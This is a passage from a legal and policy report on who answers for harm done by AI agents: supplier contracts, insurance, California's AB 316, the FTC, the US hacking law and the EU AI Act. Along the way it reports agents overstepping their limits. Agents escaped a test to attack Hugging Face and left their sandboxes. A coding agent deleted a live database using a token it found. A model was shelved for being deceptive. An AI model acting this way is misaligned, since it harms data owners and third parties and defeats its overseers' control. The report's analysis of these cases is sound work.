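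The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission may have a stronger case on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe in July, because providers have duties for models on the market. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August, so OpenAI could also dispute whether they apply to an attack in July.

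A broad reading of the exemption would have the odd result that the law applies to a company's models with their full set of safeguards but not to its experiments with those safeguards switched off, when outsiders are most exposed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: deciding not to release

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Neither a deployer nor a separate tool maker has the power to do this. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

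A customer would have struggled to find this out. PocketOS could have hidden a token from its agent, but it couldn't have compared an unreleased model's honesty with its predecessor's. Holding back a model also protects every customer, including those who never read safety reports. Anthropic had made a different choice in February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 despite the risky behaviour it disclosed.

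OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so nothing outside the company guaranteed this decision. Delaying a model puts a company at a disadvantage when competitors keep releasing theirs, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That could mean that more training had fixed the faults, which is the purpose of a delay, but outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

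A decision about release also comes too late for some risks. OpenAI was only testing the model behind the July attack internally, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes it as "released". Refusing to sell it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to stop the test, as it could have done on 27 June.

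## What suppliers' contracts and insurance policies say about agent damage

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, but a business whose own agent deletes its data has usually accepted its supplier's terms, often with a click. Under the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), the customer bears nearly all of such a loss.

### The documents and their dates

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses and developers, while consumers have separate terms. The version of the commercial terms captured in October 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, was still dated 17 June 2025.

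OpenAI's business customers accept two documents. The main services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular features and override the main agreement if the two conflict.

Anysphere also has two contracts. Its *Terms of Service* apply to people who sign up by themselves and took effect on 13 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026). Its *Master Services Agreement* is for businesses and is undated. The agreement lists SpaceXAI as an affiliate, so the current wording is probably from around 14 August, when SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, as Cursor (2026) announced. Anysphere's product, Cursor, became Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

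### The terms compared

A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues that party. The OpenAI entries on warranties and on responsibility for outputs come from the May 2025 version of its agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor, self-serve | Cursor, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for agents' actions and all use of outputs | Customer, for all code that runs automatically | Customer, for all code that runs automatically |
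| Warranty of performance | None | Works as documented in all material respects | None | Works substantially as documented |
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, and any lost data, revenue or profits |
| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 6 months, or $100 if greater | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
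| When the supplier's cap doesn't apply | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | No exceptions | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Outsiders' claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property |
| Customer's duties | Decide where a person should review outputs before use | Set instructions and limits; review the agent's actions | Provide safeguards, testing and monitoring | The same, and keep backups |

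Anthropic's clause on human review suits a chatbot better than an agent. A customer can read a draft letter before sending it, but an agent's output includes tool calls, which the harness may carry out immediately. Anthropic leaves the customer to judge where human review is appropriate, so a business that keeps Claude Code's default, auto mode, has arguably made that judgement without realising it.

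OpenAI's newest clause is more realistic. It calls for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, and it applies to "dots", the company's personal agents, and to "related agentic features". OpenAI doesn't say whether those features include Codex. The separate clause on Codex covers only software licences.

Anysphere's terms put the most risk on the customer. A customer who lets Cursor run code without confirmation assumes all the risk, explicitly including data loss and system outages. But the clause applies only to a clearly labelled feature that the customer has enabled, so it would probably not cover the bug Crane described, in which an agent kept running commands in Plan Mode after the user told it not to.

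The warranties in the two agreements that have them could help in a similar way. If a supplier's manual describes a guardrail that blocks destructive commands and the guardrail fails, the customer can argue that the supplier broke its warranty. Anthropic's agreement has no such warranty, so its customers would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence. Customers have less protection when features are still in testing. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for beta services, and companies often launch agent features as previews.

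The indemnities cover a different kind of harm. If a software company sues a customer because an agent's code infringes its copyright, the supplier generally pays for the defence and any damages, without a cap. If the agent deletes other people's records, the supplier pays nothing towards their claims. Destructive operations were far more common than copyright violations in the GitHub complaints. Those complaints understate copyright disputes, which would rarely be reported as bugs, but copyright is still the lesser worry for someone deploying an agent with database access.

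### A $200,000 loss on a $500 subscription

Suppose a business that sells booking software has paid its supplier $500 a month for over a year. Its agent deletes the live database. The business loses $120,000 in revenue and spends $80,000 rebuilding the data. The most it can recover is

R = min(D, C)

where D is the loss that it can prove and that the contract doesn't exclude, and C is the cap.

| Contract | Cap | Most the business could probably recover |
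|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 × $500 = $6,000 | $6,000 |
| OpenAI | 12 × $500 = $6,000 | $6,000, or more after gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Cursor, self-serve | 6 × $500 = $3,000 | Nothing if code ran automatically; otherwise $3,000 |
| Cursor, business | 12 × $500 = $6,000 | Nothing if code ran automatically; otherwise little or nothing |

In the best ordinary outcome, the business would recover 3% of its loss, but it would first have to show that the supplier was at fault.

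The exclusions determine how much of the loss is recoverable. A court would quite possibly treat the lost revenue as indirect under any of these contracts. The $80,000 is more arguable. Anthropic lists lost data only as an example of indirect damages, so a customer could argue that the cost of rebuilding the data is a direct loss, recoverable up to the cap. Anysphere's business agreement prevents that argument by excluding lost data "whether direct or indirect". That agreement's exception for gross negligence removes the cap but not this exclusion.

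A cap based on fees also does not depend on what the agent can reach. After a single monthly payment, the Anthropic and OpenAI caps would be $500. To get a cap of $200,000, the business would have to spend about $16,700 a month.

Few businesses would find $6,000 worth pursuing. Anthropic and OpenAI require arbitration, a private alternative to court. Anysphere dropped arbitration in August and now requires customers to sue in one of two Texas counties. Its self-serve terms apply this requirement to earlier events, so a customer harmed in April might also have to sue there. The same terms set a deadline of one year for federal claims and two years for state claims.

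In 2025, California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury. Californian law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe. But the ruling would rarely help a customer whose agent deleted something by mistake, because that is very unlikely to be a wilful injury by Anthropic.

### What outsiders can still claim

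Because a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, the supplier's cap limits what the booking business can claim from the supplier, but not what the business owes anyone else.

Suppose ten of the business's own customers each lose $15,000 because their bookings are gone. How much they can claim depends on their contracts with the business. If those contracts cap its liability at a year's fees, $2,400 per customer, they could recover at most $24,000 in total. Without a cap or an exclusion, they could claim the full $150,000. In that case, the business would lose $350,000 and might recover $6,000.

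Some of the people harmed, such as a driver whose licence details the agent leaked, may have no contract with anyone involved. They never agreed to a cap on liability, so they keep whatever claims the general law gives them against the business and possibly the supplier.

Contracts can still change who finally pays. Anthropic's customers agree to defend the company against outsiders' claims "related to" their inputs, and the cap doesn't apply to this obligation. If the driver sued Anthropic, the company could argue that the claim related to the business's instructions to the agent. The business might then owe Anthropic far more than the $6,000 maximum it can recover from the company. The argument could fail, particularly to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the law. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar indemnity for claims related to the customer's content.

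A liability cap in the tool supplier's contract does not necessarily protect a separate company that supplies the model. A business in PocketOS's situation has a contract with Anysphere but may have none with Anthropic. In its current business agreement, Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of its model suppliers but doesn't extend its liability cap to them, and it gives no contractual rights to third parties outside its corporate group. The business could therefore sue Anthropic without being limited by Anysphere's cap. It would still need a legal basis for the claim, which is difficult to establish when the only harm is financial.

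### What insurance covers

Businesses usually insure against other people's claims with a general liability policy. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to policies for finished products and completed work. Their definition of generative AI includes models that produce code, so a coding agent would fall within it.

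Each insurer decides whether to add an exclusion, so a business has to check the wording of its own policy at renewal. If an agent controlling warehouse equipment injures another company's worker, an operator whose policy has the broad exclusion could be uninsured.

The new wording changes very little for the deleted database, because general liability insurance doesn't pay for a business's own losses and the standard American policy already excluded claims for lost electronic data. The customers' $150,000 claim would fit better under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in a professional service. The cost of rebuilding the data would fall under cyber insurance, if any policy covered it.

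However, cyber policies are often written for attacks by intruders, and the agent in this example used access the business had given it. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, which might include a mistaken deletion. A business would do well to get written confirmation from its insurer of whether such a deletion is covered before giving an agent production access. AI exclusions are also appearing in other kinds of policy. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of professional and management liability cover.

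Specialist cover has begun to appear. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Such cover could help customers even without a payout, because an insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to test an agent properly, which a small customer can't do. So far, these products seem to suit companies that sell AI systems better than a business with a $500 subscription.

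### Should deployers carry the risk?

One argument for leaving the risk with deployers is that they are better able to judge and control it. The booking business let its agent reach the live database and knew what the data was worth, while Anthropic or Anysphere would see only a $500 account. A business that could recover its whole loss would also have less reason to keep backups. Anysphere tells self-serve customers that it wouldn't offer the service without these liability limits.

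That last claim is hard to accept for isolated accidents. If each year one in 1,000 such customers lost $200,000, the average cost would be $200 per customer, or about 3% of a $6,000 annual bill. The supplier could include that in the price. The accident rate is invented, but it would have to be many times higher to make the product unaffordable. Failures with a common cause are a better argument for a cap. If one faulty update led agents to delete data at 1,000 such businesses in the same week, the losses would total $200 million.

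The case against capping suppliers' liability is strongest for small customers. They can't inspect the model or tell from a settings menu how often a classifier misses a destructive command. The supplier sees failures across all its customers and can correct a fault for everyone, but a $6,000 cap gives it little financial reason to hurry, apart from protecting its reputation. Small customers also can't realistically negotiate the terms, though large ones sometimes can. In Anysphere's business agreement, a negotiated order form takes priority over the standard terms.

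Deployers' control over access is a good reason to make them bear losses that narrower access would have prevented, but not losses from a safeguard that the supplier advertised and that didn't work. OpenAI and Anysphere already promise their business customers that the product will broadly match its documentation. A higher liability cap for breaches of that promise would give customers some protection against faults they can't see, without making the supplier pay whenever a customer had no backup.

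## Who answers for an agent in the United States: AB 316 and the FTC

People who never accepted a supplier's contract have to rely on the general law, which in the United States is mostly state law that judges and legislators developed for harm done by people and ordinary products. California has made one small change for AI. Since 1 January 2026, a company sued there over harm done by its AI can't argue in its defense that the AI acted on its own.

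### The defence that AB 316 removes

AB 316 added Section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that the plaintiff blames for a harm. This covers most of the parties behind an agent. The model developer and the tool maker develop or modify it, and the deployer, even a lone freelance programmer, uses it. A cloud provider that only received the agent's command, as Railway did, probably isn't covered.

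None of these defendants may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether another person or company was at fault. The table shows how this applies to a software company whose agent has deleted a customer's records.

| The company's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
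|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the records by itself, so we aren't liable | No |
| The customer had already lost the records in another way | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected the agent to search other files for a token | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The cloud provider should have delayed the deletion | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |
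| The agent itself bears 80% of the fault | Almost certainly not, because an agent isn't a "person or entity" |

Under AB 316, a defendant can't excuse itself by saying that the agent did something nobody had asked for, but it may use that fact to show that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. That argument gets weaker as suppliers publish more about their models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes the model using tokens it had found, so a company that sells access to the model would struggle to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

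Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared the bill would bar all evidence about how an AI system behaved. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for the final vote, records a 2 September 2025 amendment that specified which defences remain.

AB 316 creates no new liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) stresses that plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case, and a supporter of the bill told the committee that the bill wouldn't make this easier. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the bill forbids, so the legislature was acting preemptively. That is sensible enough, but it leaves most of the hard questions unanswered.

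### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee's one example of a company trying this defence comes from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. A page linked from that answer said the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

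Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Both Californian analyses quote a news report in which the airline calls its chatbot a "separate legal entity". In the decision, Rivers uses those words to summarize what the argument amounted to, and he notes that the airline never explained it. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the legislature's account suggests that companies seriously blame their software.

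No American court has to follow the ruling, and its facts were simple. The chatbot gave wrong information to the airline's own customer on the airline's own site, and no outside supplier was a party. Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not hold it automatically liable for whatever the chatbot wrote, so a deployer that could show it took reasonable care in setting up its agent might avoid liability.

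### Negligence and the price of a safeguard

California holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. A plaintiff claiming negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. The fault lies in a human decision, such as leaving a powerful access token where an agent can read it, so it doesn't matter whether the agent intended anything.

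How much care is enough? Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the *T.J. Hooper* decision about the tugboats without radios, suggested a test in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so a more exact version is

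B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

Suppose a company makes booking software for car rental firms. Giving its agent a token that can't reach live data would cost $1,500 a year in engineers' time. The token would lower the chance that the agent deletes the bookings from 2% to 0.2% a year. A deletion would cost the rental firms and their customers $150,000, so the token prevents an expected loss of (0.02 − 0.002) × $150,000 = $2,700 a year. Because this is more than the token's $1,500 cost, leaving it out is careless by Hand's test.

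These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If both probabilities were half as large, the precaution would prevent only $1,350 of expected loss, and a reasonable company could skip it. Nobody can yet measure the probabilities well enough to tell 2% from 1%. The test is more useful when the cost of the precaution is far from the expected loss it would prevent, as when a company could have moved a token out of a stray file in a few minutes.

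Courts rarely make this calculation. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a plaintiff would probably cite the supplier's warnings or official guidance, such as that from the six cyber agencies.

A negligence claim can depend more on the kind of loss than on the quality of the precautions. California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost income during a huge gas leak but had no injury or property damage. The losses from a deleted database are also mostly financial.

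### An employer's responsibility without an employee

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers answer for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying the doctrine to AI agents would help victims, because they wouldn't have to identify which safeguard was missing. It also fits overeager actions. An employee who deletes a storage volume to get past a login error is still doing the job, though badly, and an employer can be liable even for acts it had forbidden.

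The doctrine is hard to apply to agents because it requires an employee who has done something wrong. An agent isn't a legal person and can't be careless in the usual sense, so a court would have to ask whether the same act would have been careless in a human. American courts haven't settled whether to apply that test.

If they did, they would also have to decide which company counts as the employer. The deployer seems the better candidate, since it sets the tasks, grants access and profits from the work. But the model developer shaped how the agent behaves, and the deployer can't retrain the agent as it might an employee. AB 316 doesn't settle the question, because it removes a defense without determining which company is liable.

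### Is an agent a product?

Product liability applies to those who make or sell a defective product, and the victim generally doesn't have to prove that the maker or seller was careless. California has two tests for a defective design. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

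That second test could be powerful against a tool maker. The maker holds most of the evidence, and it would have to justify choices such as letting commands that contain a stray credential run without approval.

But courts have often treated software as a service, which falls outside these rules. That may be changing. In an early ruling in one case in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed against Character Technologies, after the suicide of a teenager who had used it. Product liability also generally covers injuries and damage to other property, not lost income, and it's doubtful whether deleted records count as property.

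### Two drivers

Suppose the rental software company's agent deletes its live data, as happened at PocketOS. A driver arrives to collect a car, the staff have no booking, and the driver pays $400 extra to rent one elsewhere. In a worse case, the database also held a note that a car's brakes needed repair. The note disappears, the rental business rents the car out, and a driver is hurt in a crash.

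| Route | Driver who paid $400 more | Driver hurt in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the rental firm | Good claim, subject to the contract's terms | Possible, but a negligence claim against the firm is more natural |
| Negligence by the software company | Weak, because the loss is purely financial | Fairly strong if a cheap safeguard was missing |
| Software company liable as if it were an employer | Weak for the same reason, and untested | Possible but untested |
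| Product liability of the tool maker or model developer | Very weak, because nobody was hurt | Possible if the court treats the agent as a product and finds a design defect |

The best option for the driver with the $400 bill is to claim against the rental firm for not supplying the car it promised, without bringing the agent into it. The firm can then recover from the software company whatever the contract between them allows.

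The injured driver can bring more kinds of claims but must prove more. The software company could argue that the rental firm should have inspected the brakes, or that its staff never read such notes. AB 316 allows both arguments. It would only bar the company from arguing that its agent alone caused the crash.

### The FTC chairman's view of agents as tools

Few people sue over $400, but a regulator can act for many of them at once. At the federal level, that regulator is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he said it was not the time for new laws and criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people to escape liability. He argued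 that when someone "tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool.

This works for an agent that carries out a fraud its owner ordered. It works less well for the most damaging cases so far, such as PocketOS's, where nobody told the agent to delete anything. Ferguson may still be right that the company should answer for the result, but the reason would have to be that it set up or supervised the tool badly, which someone would have to prove.

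Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need unalterable logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. That is a lot to infer from a conference remark, though a company with no logs would find it harder to defend itself.

It's less clear what Ferguson expects of developers. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought it wrong to punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and under his leadership the agency cancelled the order. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summarises the new position as placing accountability on "human operators". If that means deployers, the position places more responsibility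 on Anthropic's customers than on Anthropic.

The agency's inquiry suggests the opposite. On 30 September, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quoted a senior official confirming an industry-wide investigation into possible dangers to consumers. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation also covers METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and reportedly covers incidents in which agents left their sandboxes. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC plans to seek testimony from executives.

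To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Even a successful case might do little for the two drivers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, and victims can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The White House shares Ferguson's preference for existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The day before the FTC's inquiry became public, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*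 (2026). Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could pursue a company that breaks them.

This approach is defensible because judges decide on facts that have already happened, while a detailed rule about agents could be out of date within a year. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects to lose. Stanciuc also reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

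Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful about civil claims at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said the FTC's powers and state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, could both hold AI companies to account, because judges have adapted old principles to new situations for centuries. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, is an early test of that view. Weil's warning seems strongest for criminal law and for harm that happens despite everyone taking reasonable care.

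### A hacking law that requires intent

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an easy case. Ohm told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would turn them into a criminal indictment.

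But no employee told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the law as it stands. Prosecutors can't easily prove intent on the company's part either, because its criminal liability depends on what particular employees intended, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains.

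Some lawyers disagree. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that running a skilled hacking agent with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could count as reckless under the part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage, and that the victims could also sue for damages.

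Under this provision, however, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The person must still have accessed the computer "intentionally", according to the wording Cohen and colleagues quote. Their two precedents don't remove this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program designed to spread to other people's computers, and in *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker sent a software update to a customer's car. In both cases a human meant the software to reach those machines and misjudged what it would do there, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test.

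Kajunju's argument has a similar gap. If a company knew that agents sometimes escape, that shows it ran a risk, which is good evidence of negligence, but it doesn't show that the company intended a break-in. An executive order in June directed the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

The hacking law matters most when an agent gets into someone else's systems. It would have been irrelevant at PocketOS, where the agent used the company's own token on the company's own data.

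### What Congress might change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to fill this gap by amending the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators criminally and civilly liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. These details come from a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and using it in a criminal law would be a large step because employees could face prison for misjudging how a model behaves.

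Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act covers only civil claims. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt this kind of strict liability.

In the booking-software example, a 0.2% risk remains even with the narrow token in place, an expected loss of $300 a year. Under negligence law, the people harmed bear that loss because nobody was careless. Strict liability would move it to a company that can spread it across all its customers, and the victims would not have to prove what a laboratory should have done. The objection to Trahan's draft is that it puts the loss on the developer, when at PocketOS both the customer and the cloud provider could have prevented the loss more cheaply.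 A strict rule would need some way to share the cost with them.

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private individuals sue as well as attorneys general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. A House bill would instead set security standards for agents, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.

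Other drafts could weaken state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate proposal from September that would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws. It could displace AB 316, depending on the final wording. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, since it isn't about AI. If the government wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, it would be odd to override state laws that help people bring them.

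### When several suppliers' agents cause one harm

All these routes work only if the victim can find out whose agent did the damage. Suppose the rental software company uses a coordinating agent from supplier X and asks it to tidy up old records. X's agent passes the job to an agent from Y, telling it to archive bookings that are "no longer active". Y's agent takes this to include bookings that haven't started yet, and tells a database agent from Z to remove them. Z's agent follows the instruction. Each supplier can plausibly say its own agent behaved reasonably.

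In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that existing doctrines fit this situation badly. Product law has rules for a manufacturer that builds other companies' parts into its product, but they assume that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas here X's agent chose Y's agent during the job. Employer-style responsibility requires someone who put the agent to work, and the rental software company may not know that Z's agent was involved.

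She also writes that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three suppliers loses the defence. The text seems clearer than that, because it covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that the plaintiff blames. If the plaintiff blames all three agents, none of the suppliers can argue that the AI acted autonomously. The law's weakness is that each supplier may still blame the other two, because AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence of other companies' fault.

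California's general law helps victims a little. Defendants who share the fault for a financial loss are each liable for all of it, so a victim can collect everything from one company, leaving it to recover the others' shares. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The state's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that his shot wasn't the one. But both hunters had plainly been careless, whereas with three agents and no record of what passed between them, a victim may be unable to show that any supplier was careless.

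Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log entry at every handover between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, since a log is of little use if nobody can connect "agent B" to a company. Some of the technical groundwork exists. NIST, the American standards agency, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published common formats for recording what agents do, though no law yet requires anyone to use them.

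One of her options for dividing the loss is to presume that X, the developer of the coordinating agent, is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Victims would then have an obvious company to sue, and X would have a strong reason to keep good logs, because it would need them to shift the blame to Y or Z. The presumption would be unfair to X if the deployer had picked the other agents or given them too much access. X could rebut it in that case, but only if its logs also covered what the deployer had set up.

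## Who answers for an agent in the European Union: the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive contains a rough counterpart to Srinivasan's proposal to presume that one supplier is responsible. If an agent's maker fails to hand over relevant evidence, a court must presume that the agent was defective. But the Directive protects only private individuals, so a business whose agent deletes its database cannot use it to claim compensation.

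The AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong, and regulators enforce them with fines. It doesn't entitle victims to compensation, and most of its detailed rules don't apply to coding agents.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives companies duties according to their role. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A business that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

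| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties for an ordinary coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Usually documentation and information about the model; more for the most capable models |
| Tool maker | Provider of an AI system | Few, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with AI |
| Business that runs the agent | Deployer | Help its staff learn about AI |
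| Private user | None | None |
| Cloud provider | Usually none | None for carrying out the agent's commands |

If the PocketOS deletion had happened in the EU, Anthropic would have been the provider of the model under the AI Act, Cursor's maker would have been the provider of the system, and PocketOS would have been the deployer. Railway, whose API deleted the data immediately, would probably have had no role under the Act.

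Real supply chains are often more complex than these roles suggest, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) also distinguishes fine-tuners, who train somebody else's model further, from integrators, who build somebody else's model into a product. The roles fit even less well when one supplier's agent delegates work to another supplier's agent mid-task.

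### What model developers must do

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers must also keep technical documentation and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. For a coding agent, the explanation could mention a tendency to use access tokens it happens to find. The Act doesn't oblige the maker of an ordinary coding tool to act on this information.

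The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". Article 55 also requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the leading companies' models exceed. These are among the rules behind the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

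A systemic risk must be large enough to significantly affect the Union's market. A model's general tendency to break into other companies' systems could qualify, but the loss of one business's database would not.

### Why a coding agent usually isn't high-risk

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* gives two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Writing and deploying software isn't on the list. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) describe the list as exhaustive.

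The nearest entry is critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud computing. It covers only safety components, which the European Commission interprets as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, such as an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. AI that manages trouble tickets there isn't high-risk, and Amazon's Kiro agent, which deleted part of a cloud service, probably isn't either. The operator must also be one that a member state has formally identified as critical.

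An agent that could erase thousands of customers' data may therefore fall outside the class that includes the fire alarm. The Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, but an argument that the agent qualifies on that ground would probably fail because the draft guidelines require a direct protective function.

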